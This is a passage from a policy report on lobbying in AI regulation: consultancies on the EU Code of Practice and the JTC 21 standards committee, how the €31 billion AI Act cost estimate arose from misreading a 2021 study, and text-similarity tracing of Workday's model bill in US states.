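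Submissions would be more informative if governments explained what they did with them, but Aaronson and Moreno found that Australia, Colombia and the United States largely failed to do so. California offers a better model. In September 2024 the governor asked three experts to advise on frontier AI. Their group circulated a draft in March 2025 and invited comments through a form that also asked respondents about themselves. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), includes a section on the criticisms the group received and the changes it made.

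## Consultancies in government contracts and standards committees

Most consultation submissions name the organisation that sent them. Consultants can also help make rules without submitting anything, by working for the government that writes them or by sitting on a committee that drafts technical standards. Evidence of this work is in contracts and committee rosters. In the EU, campaigners used both as grounds for complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. One complaint concerned the consultancies that supported the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the other concerned JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for high-risk AI systems.

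### The contract to support the Code of Practice

In July 2024, a month before the AI Act entered into force, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that outside consultants would manage the drafting of the Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office gave the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, which belongs to the Accenture group, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that was in effect working as a policy consultancy. CEPS and Wavestone had also worked on the study that supported the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act.

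In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Other participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The contractors did not write the Code and had no say over whether the Commission would accept the final text.

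Their control was over the process and is harder to describe. A firm that manages a drafting exercise would normally schedule meetings, circulate drafts and collect comments, and these tasks matter more when there are many comments. The first draft alone drew about 350 responses on one feedback form. If a contractor summarised them for the thirteen experts, its summary could have made some objections look common and others marginal, though this is only a possibility. The Commission holds the contract, progress reports and a final report, which would be much better evidence of what the contractors did than a list of their other business partners.

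The tender specifications barred bidders with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that both consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, had such interests, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. In 2023 Wavestone said it would work with Microsoft to introduce Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in French companies. It won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Accenture, Intellera's parent group, earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services.

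The two sides could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether they amounted to a breach of the rule. The campaigners read it strictly and wanted the Commission to reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, but the tender's wording covers only interests that could harm the work. Under that wording, the Commission would have to ask what Wavestone stood to gain from a particular kind of Code, which isn't obvious. A firm that installs Copilot benefits if Microsoft can sell its models easily, which is a reason to prefer light duties. But consultancies also sell advice on complying with regulation, and a long, demanding Code would bring them more of that work.

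A strict rule would exclude many of the firms that know the subject, because most large consultancies now sell AI services. The Commission could have avoided the problem by using its own staff, as it later chose to do when reviewing AI standards, but the AI Office was new and understaffed in 2024.

The campaigners had a precedent. In 2020 the Ombudsman examined the Commission's choice of a division of BlackRock, an investment company with large holdings in fossil fuels, to study sustainability rules for banks. She ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest and called for new procurement guidelines, according to Keating's *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. Her criticism was of the Commission's checks, so the matching question for the Code is what the AI Office asked Wavestone and Intellera about their AI business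 before it signed.

The two groups planned to file their complaint on 4 June 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not answered the follow-up questions they sent after publishing their investigation in April. The Commission denied the investigation's separate claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than other participants, but it does not seem to have replied publicly about the contractors. Eighteen months after the planned filing date, the Ombudsman does not seem to have published an inquiry or a decision on the complaint, so the allegation remains untested. Any inquiry would probably have come too late to affect the drafting, because the final Code appeared five weeks after that date.

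Similar disputes have arisen outside AI. In July 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and three other groups complained directly to the European Commission's energy department about a consultancy's conflicts of interest in work on hydrogen, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission*.

### How a standard passes through JTC 21

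Consultants take part more directly in writing standards, because they can sit on the committee as experts. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee is JTC 21, to write standards for the AI Act. It issued a revised request in 2025 that covers the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards organisations, so a company with offices or consultants in several countries has several ways to take part in most stages of a draft.

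| Stage | Who takes part | How one interest can appear several times |
|---|---|---|
| Five working groups draft the text by consensus | Individual experts whom national bodies have appointed | Employees and consultants of one company join from different countries |
| The committee takes strategic decisions | National delegations | The company helps to settle the position of several countries |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, by commenting through a national body | The company comments in several countries |
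| Formal vote | National members of CEN and CENELEC | The company again helps to settle several national positions |
| Assessment | Commission staff | No direct route through the committee |

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the reference is published. The European Parliament and national governments can still object afterward, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

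Each country's delegation takes its position from a "mirror committee", a national group of companies, researchers and others who follow the European work. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national body in every EU country where it has a branch, pay the membership fee and ask to be part of the delegation. Other people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

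In the working groups, experts represent themselves and their employers, and the group proceeds by consensus. One expert described people from seven countries making very similar points, so that the room seemed to agree, until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". If 20 people attend a meeting and seven work for that company, they make up 35% of the room, even if they are only 3.5% of a 200-member committee. Counting them as seven countries in favour is a mistake, like a legislator treating several endorsements from one sponsor as independent opinions.

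The same company has less weight in the national votes, at least on paper. The Dutch mirror committee has 52 listed members, so one seat is about 2% of the total. But an officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write anything, which makes one writer at least 20% of those drafting. Membership lists are therefore a poor guide to who does the drafting, though the officer's estimate covers only one country.

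The few national bodies that publish their member lists show a similar balance. Industry has 30 of the 52 Dutch seats and more than half of the French and British ones. Civil society has about 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. Academics have a larger share, with 18% in France and about one in five in Britain. These countries may not be typical, because bodies that publish their lists could differ from those that keep them private.

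Microsoft employees also regularly head at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee has agreed, but has a say in how it is put. An anonymous member of JTC 21 said that a skilled delegate can abstain in a way that prompts everyone else to object.

Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024 with the Irish standards body. The Commission answered that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath. This is a reasonable answer about the venue, but the venue is probably the least important of Microsoft's advantages.

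### Who is on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21. For a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members. It found most of them on LinkedIn, by searching for people who mentioned the committee or whom others' posts described as members, and a few through conference pages and similar sources.

| Type of member | People | Share of the 143 |
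|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these four groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together have 78 people on the campaigners' list, or 55%, which is the basis for the campaigners' claim that business dominates. The campaigners could not confirm every membership and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The Commission, which can see the register of members, put the total at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The effect of the missing people depends on how many there are, so the table below uses totals of 200, the lowest consistent with the Commission's answer, and 300, in case the committee is much larger.

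| Size of committee | People the study missed | Business share if none of them are from business | Business share if all of them are | Proportion of them that would bring business to exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57 | 39% | 68% | 39% |
| 300 | 157 | 26% | 78% | 46% |

Business would lose its majority in the smaller committee if fewer than 22 of the 57 missing members came from companies or consultancies, and in the larger one if fewer than 72 of the 157 did. For that to happen, the missing members would have to be clearly less tied to business than the ones the study found, although the gap need not be wide in the larger committee.

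Consultants may well be more open online about sitting on standards committees than other members are, which would inflate their share in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. The organisation saw no reason to expect any group to be more open than another, but a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has an obvious reason to advertise a committee seat, and a civil servant has much less. Some companies, on the other hand, might prefer their employees not to mention their seats.

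The sample is weaker evidence for the narrower claim that a few very large technology companies dominate. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one, for a total of at least 11 people, or 8%. Huawei had another four, and at least two members worked for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms, most of which had only one person there. The headcount alone does not show that the biggest companies dominate. If they do, it is because they are active in several countries and have experienced staff.

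The European Commission's account has also changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman a year later, it cited the questionnaire mentioned earlier, in which people from outside industry, including "independents", were the majority.

The membership may have changed, but the two accounts could also describe the same people, depending on how consultants classify themselves on the form. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list called themselves independent, 89 of 143 people, or 62%, would count as outside companies, and the campaigners' own data would support the Commission's account. Those who answered the questionnaire may also differ from those who didn't. It came from a task group on inclusiveness chaired by a trade union representative, and members who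 care about the subject were perhaps more likely to reply. Only members and a few Commission officials can open the platform that holds the results, so outsiders can't check the categories or the response rate.

### Why a consultant's client can stay unknown

Business's share of the list therefore depends on how the consultants are counted. It is 55% if all 24 are there for companies and 38% if none are. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, two multinational consultancies, each have several people on the committee, and nobody outside the firms can say whom those people represent, if anyone. Some may simply want to learn the standards early, because clients will pay for help in meeting them.

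The rules keep a consultant's client hidden. During a meeting, participants hear an expert's name and country, and the members' platform adds only the national body that appointed the expert. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal who supplied it or where that person works, unless the official minutes include it or the person agrees.

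The EU Transparency Register does not show which clients a consultant represents on a standards committee. A consultancy has to name the clients for whom it lobbies the EU institutions, but CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and a consultant can spend years drafting a standard there without contacting an official on a client's behalf. If the firm also lobbies the Commission for the same client, the register might list that client, but the entry would not connect it to the committee seat.

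Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to make consultants declare their interests and clients, and to apply rules to JTC 21 like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission said this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but consultants could disclose their clients and still keep their seats. The Commission also said it would have to assess how disclosing members or documents would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which relies on selling standards. This concern makes sense for draft texts, but it is hard to see how publishing a list of employers would reduce sales.

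In its earlier answer, the Commission suggested that anyone interested could join a national body to see the documents. But a member from a non-profit organisation told the campaigners that it took nine months to get access. Members could read the minutes but not circulate them, because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the participating bodies.

Ernst & Young used to supply the assessors who decided for the Commission whether draft standards matched EU law, while its staff sat on committees such as JTC 21. When the campaigners asked about this, the Commission confirmed that the firm would not assess the AI standards. About a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its research centre reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. Commission staff will also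 do the final review. Using its own staff deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, at the stage where a single firm's judgment would have counted most.

### What members of the committee describe

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Those who spoke on the record included Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21. The interviews are the best source on what happens inside the working groups, but they cannot show how common a practice is, because several interviewees asked for anonymity and the organisation chose the quotations to support a critical report.

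Hallensleben said that many participants prefer standards based on good practice to requirements that authorities can enforce, and that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits use everything they have. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that a working group often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and give the group its starting point. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

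The longest dispute they described was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A Microsoft employee had edited it at the international level and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the European standard on quality management. The objection was that it deals with how an organisation runs its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert warned that the international definition would have let firms weigh those risks against profit.

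The companies did not get what they wanted. The committee agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission later ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for that part of the Act. The large firms had the numbers and experience to set the starting text, but they did not have the final say, at least where the Commission was watching and the conflict with the law was plain. The Commission may pay less attention to smaller choices, such as how much testing is enough.

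The dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies caused such delays deliberately because they preferred to settle standards internationally, but offered no document or instruction as evidence. If the suspicion is right, companies helped cause the 2026 postponement of the duties for high-risk systems. Delay also has ordinary causes, since the committee had to agree on questions that product standards had never covered, and members disagreed in good faith.

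Civil society members described the working groups more favourably than the report's title suggests. Participants are very active in the debates and believe they have improved the protection of fundamental rights. The EU funds four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, to take part in standards work. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average and cover all standards, including those for AI. The trade unions' organisation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group. None of the four can vote. Dornier doubted how much their participation would count: "We will see once the voting has passed."

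### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the committee's minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. Two months earlier, it had asked the Commission for the affiliations under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission did not reply until 28 August, when it said it held no document showing them.

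The legal argument rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor how they are made. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public interest requires access to finished standards that have legal effect. The campaigners inferred that the public should also be able to see who writes them.

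The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with thirteen questions, set out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of members with their employers. She also pointed out that the Commission had told the campaigners it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the bodies produced them, which was hard to reconcile with the court's rulings.

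In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, and said that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers. The standards bodies must report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission still defended keeping drafts, minutes and agendas secret. It argued that the ruling on finished standards does not cover them, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal refers to it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

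This reading of the judgment is tenable, but it means the public can see the text only when its choices are almost settled. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and inclusion efforts, but that transparency remained an important issue. Her staff then sought a meeting with the Commission to discuss the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

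The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

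Both sides can cite this outcome. The Ombudsman judges the conduct of EU institutions, not of private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, so she cleared the Commission's supervision but did not settle whether the committee is balanced or whom its consultants represent. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

A change in the law could go further. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards to replace the one that governs JTC 21's work. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe. The new regulation is meant to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission could do both without requiring consultants to name their clients.

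## Commissioned studies: how one compliance-cost estimate spread

Officials who write AI rules pay outside organisations for research, and lobbyists then quote the results. One such study supplied most of the early estimates of what the AI Act would cost companies. Its calculations are public, and the organisation that led the study objected in print to the best-known use of them.

### What the 2021 study calculated

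Two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, produced the study with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the think tank that later helped to run the drafting of the Code of Practice. The European Commission published it on 21 April 2021, the day it proposed the AI Act. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

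The work took about 343 hours, which costs €10,977 at €32 an hour. Adding €500 for data, €5,000 for security tests and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time brings the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of the cost of developing the system. This estimate is probably too low, because most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and the study leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Doubling every wage would raise the total to about €53,000.

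Some companies would also need a quality-management system, a documented set of procedures for keeping products up to standard. Setting one up and getting a first product approved would cost a firm with 100 employees between €193,000 and €330,050, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep, or at most €401,450 in the first year. The first-year maximum for a firm with 50 employees is about €319,000, or €202,000 if it only has to upgrade an existing system. These figures come largely from one expert at Philips, who based them on the rules for medical devices. Six of the 11 people surveyed at a workshop found them the most realistic.

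Renda and colleagues used market forecasts to extend their estimate from one system to the whole economy. They expected €66.3 billion of AI investment in the EU in 2025, enough for about 390,000 systems at €170,000 each. At €29,277 per system, compliance would cost €11.4 billion. They subtracted 36% for "business as usual", the required work that companies already do, such as checking that a product is accurate, which left €7.3 billion. They also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk and so have to meet the requirements, which reduced the total to €726 million.

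| Share of AI counted as high-risk | Existing practice subtracted? | Cost to the EU in 2025 | Cost to the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | €11.4 billion | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | €7.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | No | €4.0 billion | €11.0 billion |
| 10% | No | €1.1 billion | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | €0.7 billion | €2.4 billion |

Little evidence supports either deduction. The 36% depends on an index of how much data each sector uses and on an assumption that no sector saves more than half the cost. According to the study, nobody knew the real share of high-risk systems. A lower forecast, which the researchers thought less likely, would cut the €31.3 billion to €13.6 billion.

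The study's lowest totals also omit the cost of having products certified. Including it brings the five-year cost to €4.4 billion, a fairer figure to compare with claims about the cost of the whole Act.

### How the estimate became €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation is part of ITIF, an American think tank whose donors include several large technology companies. In July 2021 it published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), which estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

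The €31 billion almost exactly matches the first row of the table. It is the total the study's figures give if every AI system in Europe is high-risk and no company already does any of the required work. Single-year figures can differ, with the press release giving €10.9 billion for 2025 and the study's table €11.4 billion.

Most of the gap comes from the share of AI counted as high-risk. Counting all AI as high-risk instead of 10% multiplies the cost by ten, while ignoring existing practice multiplies it by about 1.3. Together, the two differences make Mueller's figure 13 times the study's €2.4 billion.

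Mueller was not the first to read the 17% this way. On 2 June 2021, almost eight weeks before Mueller's report, Razis (2021) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the Act would consume up to 17% of Europe's AI investment. The study's conclusion made this mistake easy by putting the cost of compliance at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", although by the study's own tables €726 million is only 1.1% of the investment expected in 2025. DataGuidance, a legal information service, put the 17% in its headline about the study.

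Razis also warned that a quality-management system could cost $400,000, roughly the study's €330,050 converted into dollars. Mueller's €400,000 is a different figure because it includes a year's upkeep.

### The reply from the study's authors

CEPS responded on 24 September 2021 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It inferred that Mueller had multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment, and called the result "grossly exaggerated". The requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, and even the makers of those systems would already be doing part of the work. CEPS also objected to Mueller's claim that sectors worth about 35% of the economy were high-risk, because the proposal listed particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not every AI tool in a school.

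These objections are right. The third also implies, though CEPS did not spell this out, that even if 35% of all AI were high-risk, the five-year cost would be €11 billion, about a third of Mueller's total.

CEPS was less fair about small businesses. It said its original figures were different from €400,000 and that Mueller had probably added two of them together, but the study gives €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees. Mueller's mistake was to apply that figure to a smaller firm, when the study's maximum for 50 employees was €319,000.

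The Commission had already made similar points to Tech Monitor, which reported that an official had called the findings "flawed" and accused Mueller of confusing the Commission's impact assessment with the supporting study. Mueller had confused the two, but the official apparently attributed the study to the European Investment Bank, which had not written it.

Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary. He also argued that if companies already did much of what the Act required, there was less need for the Act. That may be a reason to oppose the law, but it doesn't justify counting existing work as a new cost.

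Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) developed the first point that December in *More Than Meets The AI*. They argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that a school's spreadsheet macro for checking applicants' postcodes would be a high-risk system. This was a serious criticism, and it suggests that 10% could be too low. But it does not support the €31 billion estimate, which comes from a forecast of spending on AI products and would have to be recalculated if spreadsheets counted too. They repeated the figure anyway, as "upwards of €30B".

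The academic Joanna Bryson and her co-author, Meeri Haataja, examined both sides' numbers in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* and spent most of the paper on the Commission's analysis. The Commission's low estimate attracted fewer headlines than the think tank's high one but needed checking just as much.

### Who repeated the figures

The press took up the larger number quickly. ITIF reposted a news article headed *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (€31 billion), and PYMNTS ran a similar story. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) was hostile to the think tank but also printed the figure. It advised readers to check the biographies of think tanks' board members, but this would not have helped them find the error. The news stories appeared about two months before CEPS replied, so their readers would have had to find the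 correction separately.

DIGITALEUROPE used the study in the later debate on simplifying the Act. In September 2025, its publication *The Executive Brief* (2025) put the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, citing the 2021 study. In the study, that number is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, and the matching EU figure is €726 million. The study's executive summary gives the global range but not the European one, which makes the mix-up easy to understand.

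The Commission proposed amending the Act that November. On 13 March 2026, while Parliament and the Council were considering the proposal, the head of DIGITALEUROPE wrote an article about it, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). She also used the claims about 40% of profits and a 20% fall in investment. Her references include the 2021 study but neither Mueller's report nor the CEPS reply. The €31 billion appears only in the headline, which the magazine's editors may have written. The figure was wrong, and by then it was also out of date, since it covered 2021 to 2025 and the duties for high-risk systems had not applied in any of those years.

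Bonefeld-Dahl also presented the €3.3 billion as DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate. Digital Watch reported it that way, so readers of its summary would not know that the figure came from a study written before the law existed.

The day before the article appeared, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) told Parliament and the Council that a small or medium-sized company could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The letter wrongly credited the first figure to the Commission's impact assessment, an error CEPS had complained about in 2021. ERT, the European Round Table for Industry, published the same letter, and Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, promoted it.

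The study does give €319,000 as the maximum for a firm with 50 employees, but that figure already includes the first year's upkeep. The initial cost alone is about €247,000, and the study's figure for upkeep is €71,400 a year, less than half of €150,000. The €319,000 also assumes that the firm has no quality-management system. The letter was partly about medical technology companies, and according to the study, most established ones already have such a system.

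The letter's higher figure of €600,000 came from a 2025 study for the German AI Association. The letter calls it an initial cost, but a footnote to Bonefeld-Dahl's article describes half of it as annual operating costs.

The Commission seems to have used its own figures during this debate. It estimated that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025), and that the whole digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, according to *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). The first figure is surprisingly large, because record-keeping made up 15% of the cost per system in the 2021 study, which would be about €109 million in 2025 for companies of every size. The Commission may have counted more kinds of paperwork or a larger market, but the comparison suggests that the 2021 study underestimated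 the cost.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also reported a heavier burden than anticipated and blamed late standards, missing guidance and delays in appointing authorities. Industry could therefore have made a good case for relief without the €31 billion estimate.

In 2021 the dispute began with the €31 billion estimate, so the Commission and CEPS had to explain why it was wrong before they could discuss what the Act would cost. Defending the 10% figure was harder than citing a large one. The correction was public and detailed, yet the €31 billion figure was back in a headline more than four years later. One case cannot show how often this happens, and this one is easier to trace than most because the study's researchers objected.

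It also cannot show that the figures changed a vote or a clause. The March 2026 letter asked for a delay and lawmakers later postponed the high-risk duties, but linking the cost figures to that decision would require an amendment, a speech or an internal note that relied on them.

### A forecast that Google paid for

Companies also pay for estimates of what AI could add to the economy. Google commissioned Ipsos' *Making AI Work for Europe* (2026), which combines a quick review of existing evidence with the views of senior experts. It says widespread adoption of generative AI could raise the EU's GDP by up to €1.2 to €1.4 trillion, or 8%, over ten years, mainly through higher productivity.

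Google's role is clear from the report, but Ipsos attributes the forecast to "industry modelling". The source is probably Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU*. Readers have to go back to that earlier document to check the assumptions or find out who paid for the modelling.

The forecast is also easy to misread as a total gain over ten years, which would average less than 1% of GDP a year. It must mean that yearly output would be 8% higher by the end of the decade, because if €1.2 to €1.4 trillion is 8% of GDP, then GDP is €15 to €17.5 trillion, roughly what the EU produces in one year. The larger assumption is that adoption will be widespread, which companies and regulators disagree about.

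Officials do not seem to have cited the Ipsos report publicly. It came out in March 2026, too late for the Commission's proposal but while Parliament and the Council were still working on it.

Even if every AI system were high-risk, compliance would cost €11.4 billion a year, less than 1% of the €1.2 trillion forecast. Losing a fifth of the gain because companies invested less would cost at least €240 billion a year. An official who believed the forecast should therefore worry much more about whether the Act deters investment than about compliance costs. Mueller's press release includes no calculation for the 20% fall in investment. According to the 2021 study, some companies might avoid high-risk AI altogether, but the study includes no estimate of how many.

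## Comparing texts: requests, model bills and the rules adopted

Researchers can trace a request for a particular change more easily than a cost estimate, because they can compare the request with the text that lawmakers later proposed or adopted. Lobbyists can repeat a cost estimate for years and leave no trace in the wording of a law.

### How the comparison works

The researcher first finds out what a group asked for and when. She compares this with each version of the rule and marks where the words match, where only the substance matches, and where the rule departs from the request. Then she looks for anyone else who could have supplied the same idea. Legislatures make the comparison easier when they publish their drafts side by side, as the European Parliament did with its changes to the AI Act in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

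A clause found in American bills on automated decisions shows why shared wording is stronger evidence of influence than shared aims. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* describes a confidential model bill that a news site obtained in early 2024. Workday, a large maker of human resources software, had been giving the bill to state lawmakers. Its duties covered only software built or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire.

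Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a legislator worked from Workday's draft. Many legislators would want to exempt software that plays a minor part in decisions. If 80% of those working from the draft would include such an exemption, and so would 40% of the others, finding one doubles the odds that the legislator used the draft and raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Far fewer legislators would come up with the phrase "controlling factor" on their own. If 60% of those working from the draft would use it, and 2% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability from 50% to 97%.

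The 2% is too low once the phrase appears in other bills, because legislators copy one another. If 20% of legislators without the draft would pick the phrase up from another state's bill, finding it only triples the odds that a legislator had the draft, which makes the probability 75%. Searching for other sources of the phrase therefore matters as much as finding the match.

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, used software to compare three model bills with 1,804 state and federal bills on AI introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They scored the similarity of two sentences by how much text they would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other. They counted a bill as highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or more against sentences in that bill.

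A text-similarity score measures copying and ignores legal effect. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in the phrase "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision" leaves a match of about 91%, well above the threshold, but can change which systems the rule covers. If software ranks 200 applicants and a manager interviews the top 20 and hires one, the employer can say that the manager's judgement controlled the decision, but could hardly deny that the ranking was a substantial factor.

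Other software compares meaning instead of words. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) matched lobby groups' position papers with speeches by members of the Parliament. The researchers had no list of true links, so they checked the results against retweets and published meetings. Given one pair with such a link and one without, their best method ranked the linked pair higher about 77% of the time. This is accurate enough to help find patterns across many members, but too unreliable to establish a link in a single case.

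### Workday's bill in the state legislatures

Besides Workday's draft, Pham and colleagues used two model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released one in December 2023, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that circulates model laws, completed the other in August 2024.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
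|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), New York (2), Massachusetts (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

Close copying seems to be rare. The 25 bills are 1.4% of the total, although that total includes hundreds of bills on unrelated matters such as setting up task forces. Workday's nine make up only about 3% of the 319 bills that Pham and colleagues classed as consumer protection and regulation of AI systems.

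Campaigners use the technique too. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence but omits its part on data security. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which co-wrote the study, endorsed that bill and has criticised Workday's model. These positions probably affected the study's choice of models more than its counts, which follow a fixed rule that anyone can reapply.

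The table does not show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, which came out only that December, so most of them were probably written before it. Most state legislatures had also finished their 2024 sessions by the time ALEC completed its model, so ALEC may have borrowed from a state.

For Workday, journalists' interviews help to fill the gap. The Record found matching language in 2024 bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. In three of those states, a participant confirmed that the company had contributed:

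- In California, the sponsor's own press release quoted Workday's Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development".
- In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill.
- In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and had also spoken to a California legislator.

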